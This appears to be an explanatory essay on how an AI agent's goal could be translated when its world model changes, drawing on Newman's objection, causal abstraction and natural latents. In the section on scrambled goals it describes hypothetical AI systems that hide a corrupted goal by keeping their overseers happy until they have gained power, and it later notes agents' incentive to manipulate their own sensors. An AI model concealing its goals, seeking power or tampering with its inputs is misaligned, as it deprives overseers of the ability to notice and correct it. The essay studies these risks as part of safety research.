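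These experiments compare networks with a known true model, so they don't test a switch from one model to another. Most also use small worlds. But they show that an agent can't infer from accurate predictions that the states match, and that whether they match depends on details of training that may not be apparent from the predictions.

### How dangerous is a scrambled goal?

Armstrong's 2011 analysis asked what an AI would do if its translation failed. He ranked the outcomes by danger:

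| Outcome | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| The utility function is scrambled and the AI can't influence its value | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| The utility function is scrambled but the AI can influence its value | People may notice the change | Very high |
| The utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | Hard to notice | Maximal |
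| The utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | Some safety precautions may survive | High |

A slightly damaged goal may be more dangerous than a badly damaged one. Armstrong thought that people might notice a bizarre goal, while a goal close to the original could look normal until the AI had gained power. He expected an AI that couldn't influence its utility to become inactive.

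Commenters doubted that the AI would become inactive. One suggested that it would gather resources to find out whether it could influence its utility, or would act as if it were in one of the unlikely worlds where it could. Armstrong replied that he meant utility that is impossible to influence, not just difficult, and that actions which are good in some unlikely worlds are bad in others. The coin example supports the commenter if the agent keeps any doubt about its new model. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to the flat model and 0.01 to a model in which one action guarantees heads and another guarantees tails. The actions are worth $0.99\times0.5+0.01=0.505$ and $0.99\times0.5=0.495$, so the agent chooses the first action solely because of the 1% possibility.

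Another commenter argued that parts of a broken AI could keep working. For example, a memory manager with limited goals might end up directing the whole system once the main goal stopped guiding it. Designers who want a safe shutdown would have to build one in. A bizarre goal might also be hard to notice, since an AI as clever as a person would see the advantage of keeping its overseers happy.

One objection to the whole scenario is that an AI never abandons its set of models if its designers specify its prior probabilities and utility function over that same set. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by how well the model predicted the data, so evidence can only shift probability among models that had some to begin with. Faced with quantum physics, the AI would grow confused or, if its original model was flexible enough, explain the new observations within that model. The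 utility function would still apply, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind.

This is right about such an agent, and the diamond-maker that imagined a giant classical computer is an example. But the designers would still need a method of translation, because with a narrow prior they risk that kind of delusion, and with a broad one they have to say in advance what the goal means in every model it contains.

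### Fallbacks

An agent could keep the old model running beside the new one instead of translating the utility function. It would predict with the new model and calculate utility by feeding its sensor readings into the old one. This works for the coin under the cup, because the old model still records that the last reading was heads. It fails in the corridor, because after three moves right from the left end, the old model gives probability 1 to the agent being at the right end, but the sensor reads "neither". That reading has probability zero in the old model, so the agent can't calculate the utility. If the designers allow for a faulty sensor, the reading counts as an error in the old model, and the agent stops one cell short of the right end with a utility of 1.

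In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard describes an agent that first learns about its environment during a training period, then looks for whatever fits the designer's description. In one example, the environment has three yes/no variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches "the variable that is not observed". The sensor readings usually repeat every seven steps, a pattern that two variables alone can't produce, so the agent can infer that a third exists and work out its value.

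Hibbard shows that the agent wouldn't overwrite its own sensor readings, even though it could. Each step brings a 1% chance of a random change, so an agent that overwrote its readings would lose track of the hidden variable, and its expected utility would fall towards the 0.5 it could get by guessing. This protection depends on the randomness, because in a fully predictable world an agent that had learned an accurate model would lose nothing by overwriting its readings.

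An agent that used this method to keep a ghost away would find no ghost in its new model, so it would at least know that its goal had no counterpart there. But Hibbard assumes an algorithm that matches descriptions to learned models and doesn't say how it would work. If the algorithm scores partial matches, as image recognition does, the designer again has to choose a threshold. And if the agent keeps learning, the description can later match something else.

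The agent could also stop and ask its designers, if it could tell when a translation had failed. One simple check is to compare the range of utilities before and after translation. For the coin, the range falls from 1 to 0, which is an obvious warning. For the ghost, it falls only to 0.67 and the readings match perfectly. Someone would have to look at the new model and notice that it contains only wind.

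## Newman's objection and other triviality arguments

A translation could match ghosts perfectly to wind because it compares only patterns, and different things can fit the same pattern. Triviality arguments are meant to show something stronger, that almost anything fits any pattern, so finding a match is no achievement. The mathematician Max Newman made such an argument in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's theory of what we can know about the physical world.

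### Russell's claim and Newman's reply

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we know external events only through the perceptions they cause. If similar events cause similar perceptions, the relations between our perceptions have the same structure as the relations between events. We can therefore infer the structure of the external world, but we can't know the relations themselves.

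Two relations have the same structure if they are isomorphic. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis 2003) retells Newman's example of a group of people and a diagram of them, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted. Being joined by a line has the same structure as being acquainted, although the two relations are different. On Russell's view, what we know from physics is like having the diagram without knowing what the lines stand for.

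Newman replied that even the diagram is almost empty of information, because any set with enough members can have any structure. Take a row of three cells, where the relation $R$ holds between each cell and the next, so $R=\{(1,2),(2,3)\}$. Three unrelated objects, a kettle, the Moon and an oak tree, can have the same structure:

1. Pair the cells with the objects in any one-to-one way, such as $r(1)=\text{kettle}$, $r(2)=\text{Moon}$ and $r(3)=\text{oak}$.
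2. Let $R'$ hold between two objects exactly when $R$ holds between their cells, so $R'=\{(\text{kettle},\text{Moon}),(\text{Moon},\text{oak})\}$.
3. Then $(x,y)$ is in $R$ exactly when $(r(x),r(y))$ is in $R'$, so $r$ is an isomorphism.

The same steps work for any structure, and we can leave out any spare members of the set. So if we learn that some relation arranges these objects in a row, we learn only that there are enough of them. The six possible pairings give six different relations, all with the right structure.

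$R'$ seems illegitimate because it is only a list of pairs. Newman called such relations fictitious, but he showed that banning them wouldn't help. If we label the kettle A, the Moon B and the oak C, then $R'$ becomes "has the label just before", which is a real relation that anyone can check. This relation is still unimportant, but Russell's theory can't exclude it for that reason, because the theory allows us to know only a relation's pattern. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote Newman's view that treating importance as a basic, unanalysable quality of the world would be "absurd". They agree with him that whether matter consists of atoms is a question for evidence. Russell's theory would reduce it to how many things there are.

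In a letter to Newman, Russell wrote that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that the claim was "either false or trivial". Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed letter is missing a "not", which would affect how we understand Russell's view of the challenge.

### Holding the observations fixed

A world model also makes claims about observations, and nobody can reinterpret those freely. The modern form of the objection takes this into account. Write a theory as $\Theta(O_1,\dots,O_n;T_1,\dots,T_m)$, where the $O$s are observational terms, such as "creak", and the $T$s are theoretical terms, such as "ghost". Its Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with a variable:

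$$\exists X_1\dots\exists X_m\;\Theta(O_1,\dots,O_n;X_1,\dots,X_m).$$

This asserts that some properties or relations fill the theoretical roles, without specifying which ones. Demopoulos and Friedman read Russell as accepting it as the proper statement of scientific knowledge.

Suppose that, according to the ghost theory, a ghost visited on 50 of 100 nights, and the floorboards creaked on 80% of those nights and 20% of the others. The Ramsey sentence is true as long as there is some set of 50 nights with these creaking rates inside and outside it. If the floorboards creaked on 50 nights in all, any 40 of those nights and any 10 quiet nights form such a set. There are about $10^{20}$ such sets, so the sentence is true whether or not the house has a ghost.

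The sentence isn't completely empty, since no set would work if the floorboards had creaked on 90 nights. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland (2013) corrects philosophers who describe the Ramsey sentence as a claim only about how many things there are. The theorem is that a Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that gets the observations right and contains the right number of unobserved things. Ketland concludes that structural realism, the modern name for Russell's view, is more or less equivalent to constructive empiricism, the view that accepting a theory means believing only that it gets the observations right.

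This would be a problem for a utility function defined on hidden states. If "warm" means only "whatever fills the warmth role in the room model", a goal of keeping the room warm comes close to a goal about thermometer readings, which de Blanc wanted to avoid.

### Three replies and what they cost

Russell replied that he had never meant to claim that we know only structure. He had assumed that perceived and unperceived events can overlap in space and time, and that we perceive such overlap among our own perceptions. The theory then includes a relation that we can recognise as well as describe. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that this was enough to escape the objection without changing the theory, which would explain why Russell seemed so untroubled by it. Demopoulos and Friedman are less satisfied, because Russell gives no clear account of which relations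 we can know directly and could extend the list whenever he got into difficulty.

We can require a map between world models to preserve the agent's actions, its sensor readings and the order in which they occur. This rules out many maps, but not the one from a warm room to a full water tank.

Another reply is that only natural relations count, not invented ones like "has the label just before". Hilary Putnam used a version of Newman's argument, described by Demopoulos and Friedman, against the idea that reality determines what our words refer to. If a consistent theory has true observational consequences and an abstract model the same size as the world, we can pair the model's objects one to one with the world's and let each theoretical term refer to whatever the pairing gives it. The theory is then true by construction. David Lewis answered that some properties are objectively more natural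 than others, and that our words refer to natural ones where possible, so "green" means green and not grue.

An appeal to naturalness must either explain what naturalness is or accept it without explanation. In 1928, Rudolf Carnap proposed treating "founded" relations, which are natural and open to experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman and reject this proposal. In *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, Bueno and Meier (2019) revive founded relations in a more practical form, in which scientists state what a theory is about (particles, genes or markets) as part of applying it. They accept that this means giving up pure structuralism.

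Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi tried to avoid restricting the relations by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence, so that accidental patterns no longer qualify. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if they also restrict the relations.

Even if naturalness can be explained, it may favour the wrong goal. The physicist's quantity is presumably the more natural of Armstrong's two successors to the concept of temperature, but people who want a warm room usually care more about the other, which is how warm something feels.

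Votsis defends structural realism without adding anything to it. We know from arithmetic that 133 plus 123 is 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and finds 256 has still learned something about those objects. Likewise, logic guarantees that some relation has a given structure, but scientists discover by experiment which structures the observed relations have. Bueno and Meier report Peter Ainsworth's objection that discovering a result by experiment doesn't make it important if logic alone would have given it, but they think it overlooks how much experimental results depend on the way the world is.

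Votsis is right about observed relations, because it takes evidence to show that a particular relation has a particular structure. The defence is weaker for hidden relations, where many candidates remain. Votsis accepts this, and draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine to argue that nothing can ever single out one interpretation, so realists must live with the ambiguity. That is harder for an agent that has to act than for a philosopher. In a variation on Newman's example, Votsis imagines painting a line between all and only those people who are acquainted. Suppose a robot is meant to help people get acquainted, and its new model represents acquaintance by these lines. The robot might then paint more lines between people instead of introducing them to each other.

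### How far the objection reaches utility translation

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations with a certain structure exist, which is little more than a claim about how many objects there are. On the second, we have substantial knowledge, because we know the structure of the actual relations between objects, though not which object is which.

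Translation between two finite-state models fits the second reading. We are given both sets of transition matrices, so we can't invent a relation to suit the map, as we did with the kettle and the Moon. Two four-cell models have 24 possible one-to-one pairings of their states. If we could choose the new model's transitions afterwards, we could make any of these pairings an isomorphism. With fixed transitions, only one pairing is an isomorphism for de Blanc's four-cell corridor, and four are for the featureless ring. The only part of Newman's objection that remains is the ambiguity between symmetric states.

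This protection depends on where the matrices came from. More than one set of hidden states can fit the data used to learn the new model, as the two models of the coloured lamp show. The translation method uses whichever set was learned and can't change it.

The objection again applies in full when we match a model to the world itself, because the world has no predefined list of states. Someone has to decide which physical conditions count as "warm", just as someone chose which nights counted as "ghost". If any grouping is allowed, a model can fit almost anything. A map between two models can at best preserve whatever connection the old model had to the world.

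The problem also returns when the map can be arbitrarily complex. Suppose each state of the new model includes a complete record of past readings. A map could then ignore everything else, run the old model on that record and output the old model's conclusions. It would report a probable ghost for any new model that records the creaks, even if that model's author had no concept of ghosts.

### Can a rock run a program?

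Philosophers of mind face the same problem when they ask what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, every physical system carries out every computation. For example, a simple machine might alternate between states A and B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, $p_1$ to $p_4$. If we map $p_1$ and $p_3$ to A, and $p_2$ and $p_4$ to B, the rock goes through the same steps as the machine.

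*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes David Chalmers's reply. Chalmers requires the computation's state to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations between the parts must match those between the components. The mapping must therefore cover what the system would have done in other circumstances. The rock fails because labelling the states it passed through doesn't show how it would have responded to a different input.

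De Blanc's criterion meets part of Chalmers's requirement because it compares every action in every state, including actions the agent never tries. But his states have no components, so a map can send a whole state of the room to a whole state of something else without matching the thermometer to one part and the heater to another.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Chalmers's conditions leave open how complicated the parts may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* how much this matters for artificial neural networks. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm.

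One of their tasks presents two pairs of items and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To look for the first result inside a network, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that gives a layer's activations new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the result "the first pair matches". They then run the network on one input, replace the assigned coordinates with their values from another input, convert everything back to ordinary activations and let the network finish. If both pairs match in the original input but the first pair does not match in the other, the network's answer should change from yes to no. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

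Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect alignment map always exists if it can be any reversible function and five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, like strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
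5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second assumption allows a map to recover the network's input, and the third ensures that, for any answer the algorithm requires, some activations produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can use these facts to make the network appear to follow the algorithm. The theorem covers interventions that swap in values from other inputs, but not arbitrary changes to the activations. It guarantees only that the map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare the map's construction to extreme overfitting.

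They then tried to learn such maps. Linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones in a small network trained on the pairs task. This would normally suggest that the intermediate results are no longer easy to find there. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly at every layer. These maps even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about pairs.

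Sutter and colleagues got stranger results with language models, which had to finish sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Kristi hands over a mango that she and Juana found, the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the other person. They found maps with 100% accuracy for untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task, scored somewhat lower. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because a model that can't do the task violates the fifth assumption.

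A translation map with this much freedom could match a goal's concepts to parts of almost any network. The agent would have a utility for every state of its new model, and the translation might pass its tests, even though the new model contributed little more than a record of its inputs.

However, simpler maps worked as training progressed. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps were close to perfect only for the fully trained model. The complexity of the simplest map that works is therefore some evidence of what the network has learned, although nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

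Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. A goal translated through one of these maps could look right in every familiar situation and go wrong as soon as the agent met someone new.

### Generalisation as the test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes implementation meaningless. Their definition of implementation allows any reversible change of coordinates, because even a complicated map gives real control over the system. Someone who knows the map can change one step of the algorithm and predict the effect on the answer. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs, after further training, and on versions of the task not yet specified.

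They illustrate this with two circuits for the pairs task. The first checks each pair and compares the results. The second checks the first pair but ignores the result, and computes the final answer directly from all four items. Under a suitable change of coordinates, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm, since the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's result for the first pair agrees with its final answer. However, to change the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second, an engineer has to rewire the part that computes the answer.

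Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the first circuit's method, we would expect them to succeed with arrows too, because the same check for matching can handle them. We would have much less reason to expect this if the child used the second circuit's method. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task.

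They also remark that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn, even with flexible networks. This seems true of only one of the algorithms, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed around 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. Maps for the other algorithms were worryingly easy to learn.

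An agent could test whether a translation map generalises by fitting it to some familiar situations and checking it on others where the old model is reliable. This would expose a map that had only memorised its examples. But if the text matched the expression in every familiar picture, this test would not settle what to do with a smiling picture labelled "sad".

The most accurate map may also not be the best one. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can say a system has misrepresented something only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to one that reproduces all the system's behaviour. Suppose the new model wrongly classifies one cold room as warm. Under a flexible enough map, the model's "warm" could simply include that cold room, and the agent would then have no error to correct.

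### Restricting the map

Linear maps are the usual compromise. Geiger and other colleagues had previously found that rotating a layer's coordinates revealed the obvious algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task, while grouping individual neurons did not. The same question arises for the small trained layers researchers use to connect two networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the linear maps never lengthen a vector, but notes that the same two causal models may still have several alignments.

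Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers were looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too weak for harder tasks, but allowing more general linear maps made false matches more likely.

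Another restriction is to require each of the simpler model's variables to have its own block of the detailed model, as in the stricter definition in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026). The paper points out that exact agreement between two models under every corresponding intervention doesn't necessarily show where the simpler model's variables are in the detailed one. The second circuit would fail the block requirement unless its coordinates were changed first, because no single part of it corresponds to "the second pair matches".

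Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, discuss theories that match patterns of brain activity to the structure of conscious experience. They argue that a match counts only if later processes in the brain use the pattern to guide behaviour. They borrow Putnam's example of an ant whose trail looks exactly like Winston Churchill, but only by accident, because nothing about Churchill affected the trail.

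For translation, this would mean mapping old concepts only to features that the new model uses in its own predictions. It would exclude the ghost that a map computes from a record of creaks, unless the new model also computes it. It would not exclude the wind, because the new model uses it to predict creaks. It also would not distinguish between the two ends of the mirrored corridor, since the new model uses both.

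## Natural latents and guaranteed translation

Besides restricting the map, we can avoid false matches by restricting the quantities that a goal refers to. Observations may support some hidden quantities so well that every good model has to contain them in some form, and a goal about such a quantity would carry over to a new model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which quantities these are.

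They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. For translation, Alice can stand for the old model, with latent $\Lambda_0$, and Bob for the new one, with latent $\Lambda_1$. Alice wants to be sure that $\Lambda_0$ is a function of $\Lambda_1$, whichever latent Bob uses. That function would be a translation map $\phi$.

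### Mediation and redundancy

A latent $\Lambda$ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once we know its value:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

It is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

In the example of the coin under the cup, the side facing up is a natural latent. Let $X_1$ be the last reading before the cup drops and $X_2$ the first reading after someone lifts it. Either reading determines which side is up, and the two readings are independent given the side. The one-state model of the covered coin predicted as well as the two-state model only because nobody ever lifted the cup. Once lifting is possible, a model has to represent which side is up to predict that the two readings will match.

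Wentworth and Lorell prove more generally that a mediator determines every redundant variable. In the exact case, a redundant variable $\Lambda_0$ equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Given any value of a mediator $\Lambda_1$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. If their common value could be either $a$ or a different value $b$, independence would allow $f_1(X_1)=a$ and $f_2(X_2)=b$ at the same time, which is impossible because the two are always equal. So $\Lambda_0$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda_1$.

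The converse is easier to prove. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent mediates, so they conclude that she has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

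A reader in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that this assumption is necessary, because otherwise Alice's latent could be a constant, which is a function of everything. But we can drop the assumption when translating a utility function. The two arguments above show that a utility function is guaranteed to translate to every mediating latent exactly when each observable alone determines the utility. A constant utility function passes this test, as it should, because an indifferent agent has no preferences to translate.

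The two models of the coloured lamp provide an example of a goal that fails the test. Let $X_1$ be the colour before a white period and $X_2$ the colour after it. The last-colour model in effect uses $X_1$ as its latent and the next-colour model uses $X_2$, the same two choices Bob has in the converse proof. The colours match only 70% of the time, so neither determines the other, and a goal about white periods that follow red is not guaranteed to translate.

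### The approximate version

Few quantities meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The entropy $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains once we know $X$, and a fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is an upper limit on both $H(\Lambda_0\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda_0\mid X_2)$. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and one in which the observables are independent given $\Lambda_1$. The theorem then becomes

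$$H(\Lambda_0\mid\Lambda_1)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

The proof attaches one copy of $\Lambda_0$ to $X_1$ and another to $X_2$. Given $\Lambda_1$, the two copies are independent to within the sum of the mediation error and one redundancy error for each copy. A variable can be independent of its own copy only if its value is certain, so this sum also limits the uncertainty about $\Lambda_0$ given $\Lambda_1$.

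In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it in two batches of 1,000. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches without error. Let $\Lambda_0$ be the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines $\Lambda_0$ exactly. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty about $\Lambda_0$ of about 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are close to fair. A rough calculation agrees with this. Since 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, only biases between 0.47 and 0.53 leave much doubt. These make up 6% of the range and each leaves about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

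The bound is therefore $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately tightens it to 0.058, because the first batch contributes no error. When $h$ bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most $h/2$ of the time. So if an agent's utility depends on which side won the first batch, the best guess from any model that explains both batches is right at least 94% of the time, or 97% with the tighter bound.

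The median is not a natural latent, because it leaves nearly 3 bits of the dependence between the batches unexplained. A batch with 900 heads leads to a quite different prediction about the other batch than one with 510 does. The goal can still be translated, since only the new model's latent has to mediate between the batches.

Temperature is an intuitive example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, any region that is small but not microscopic gives a precise estimate of the temperature, which makes temperature nearly redundant. Temperature also nearly mediates between well-separated regions, because chaotic motion makes their detailed states nearly independent once we know the temperature. This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, because if its quantum model makes the same predictions about two regions as the classical one and explains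 why they are correlated, the quantum model must determine the temperature. But the shared predictions would have to be about something both models describe, such as the readings of two thermometers, and not about the positions of atoms.

### What kind of goal carries over

If the observables are the agent's own sensor readings, a redundant quantity is a function of those readings. The designers could then have defined the goal directly on the readings, and the agent may have an incentive to manipulate its sensors. In a model that includes the lit match under the thermometer, a high reading no longer shows that the room is warm. Such a model doesn't satisfy the conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the situation where designers would most want it.

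The observables can instead be parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas, so the goal can be about the world too. But then someone has to establish that both models describe the same two regions, which is a smaller version of the original translation problem.

Redundancy prevents ties. When a quantity is redundant, its link to the observables determines which new states correspond to which old ones, and no symmetry can exchange them. On the featureless ring of four cells, no reading shows where the agent is, so its position isn't redundant and its translation isn't guaranteed. But many goals will fall outside the theorem. Another reader in the forum discussion observed that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

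The bound in bits is also an average over situations, weighted by how probable they are under the two models. An agent that acts on the translated goal changes which situations occur, and it could end up mostly in the rare ones where the translation is wrong.

### When the predictions differ slightly

An agent that replaces its model because the old one made mistakes can still use the theorem, since the two models need to agree only about the two chosen observables. But the guarantee then covers only the domain of those observables. For example, it could cover the concept of time at everyday speeds, but not at speeds where travellers' clocks and clocks at home show different times.

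Near-agreement between two agents' predictions can be much worse for translation than exact agreement. Wentworth and Lorell's own *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the counterexample. A channel carries a million-bit message, where $X_1$ is the message sent and $X_2$ is the message received. If the channel works, the two are identical and the message is a natural latent. If it is broken, they are independent and there is nothing for a latent to explain. One agent assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the channel being broken, and the other assigns the same probability to it working.

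The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million bits. Each agent's latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet one latent contains the whole message and the other contains nothing, so a goal about the message's content has no translation.

The post considers measuring closeness differently, requiring natural latents to be robust to new evidence, and defining the latents on a single true distribution instead of two agents' beliefs. It also proves a bound for one way of constructing latents, but the bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. In the later forum discussion, a co-author concedes that the theorems still aren't always robust to approximate agreement, though a version based on Solomonoff's theory of induction is.

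Some readers doubted that this was a flaw, because a short but decisive experiment can overturn a theory of how the brain works, and the researchers' concepts ought to change with it. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of latents for each of the two hypotheses and weigh them. That would preserve the goal under the hypothesis that the agent has almost abandoned, but would not settle what the goal means under the other.

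*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole and replies that the agents could settle their difference by experiment. For the channel, comparing a hundred bits of the two messages would be enough. Experiments help two agents who want to talk to each other, but an agent in an ontological crisis has already seen the evidence that moved it from one model to the other.

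### Choosing the observables

Both agents must also divide the world into the same two observables, and this division affects which latents are natural. For example, the bias of a loaded die is approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls, because each batch is enough to estimate the bias well, but not over two single rolls.

Some quantities depend on several parts together and can't be inferred from any one of them, so they are not redundant. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two independent switches are in different positions. The position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, so if the switches are the observables, a goal about the lamp is not guaranteed to translate. A reader of an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, asked how a theory built on redundancy could handle this kind of information. Dividing the observations differently can help. If the observables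 are two photographs that each show both switches, either photograph determines whether the lamp is on.

### Do natural latents exist?

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observable and accounts for all the dependence between them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) states this condition using two older measures from information theory. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that each observable determines on its own. Wyner common information is the least information that a mediator must carry about the observables. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, always lies between these two, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

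This rarely happens. Suppose two sensors report the same fair bit, except that 1% of the time the second reports a random bit. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner information falls from 1 to 0, because only constant functions of the two reports are now certain to match. The approximate theorem still works well here, because the first sensor's report mediates exactly and the second leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it.

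Continuous measurements are harder. For two normally distributed measurements, even ones that are almost identical, the best exact mediator has a redundancy error of about half a bit. In the post, this error is how much one measurement adds about the latent when we already know the other. The error remains because even two very precise thermometers agree only on the leading digits of the temperature, and an exact mediator has to account for the dependence in the last digit too. Allowing some error in both mediation and redundancy reduces the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit, according to the post. This error barely affects a goal such as keeping a room above 20 degrees, because either thermometer is almost always enough to tell whether the goal is met.

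Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser definition in which the observables need not determine the latent's value. They announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They later reported a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

### Finding the map

The theorem shows that a map exists but doesn't provide it. In principle, an agent that knows $f_1$ could construct the map by fixing a value of the new latent, using the new model to generate an example of $X_1$, and applying $f_1$ to that example. In practice, it would first have to find the part of a large model that mediates. The map may also be very complicated. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph. If the new model's latent is the raw pixels of one patch, $\phi$ has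 to compute the colour from those pixels. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the new model contains the concept of colour rather than just data from which the colour could be calculated.

Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the agents to discover which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. Their evidence that agents can do this is indirect. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar representations. One of the two researchers says that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

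### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with many latents at once, including some that only a few observables share. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so information that helps with several questions belongs in a shared notebook. Otherwise the clerk has to fetch several copies of it.

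In the mathematical version, the answers are the given variables $X_i$ and the notebooks are latent variables $Y_A$, where $A$ is the set of given variables that $Y_A$ helps to reconstruct. The effort needed to answer a set of questions $B$ is the "conditioned score"

$$\chi(B)=\sum_{A\cap B\neq\varnothing}H\big(Y_A\mid Y_C\text{ for all }C\supsetneq A\big)\ \ge\ H(X_B).$$

The conditioning is there because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the more specific ones. A condensation is perfect if, for every $B$, the cost equals $H(X_B)$, the information in the answers.

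*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a fair coin chooses animals or tools as the topic for three words. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires 4 bits, although the two words contain only 3 bits of information because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, tagged for all three words, plus one further bit for each word allows every question to be answered with the fewest possible bits. If the topic is tagged for only the last two words, some questions again require more bits than necessary.

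Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same givens correspond stack by stack, where a stack is a latent together with all the more general latents above it. The example of the three words shows why the correspondence is between stacks rather than single latents. One model might use its extra bit to separate cat and hammer from dog and saw, while another separates cat and saw from dog and hammer. Neither bit determines the other, but each is easy to work out from the other and the topic. A utility function on the topic therefore carries over directly, while one on the extra bit carries over only as a function of the other model's extra bit and topic together.

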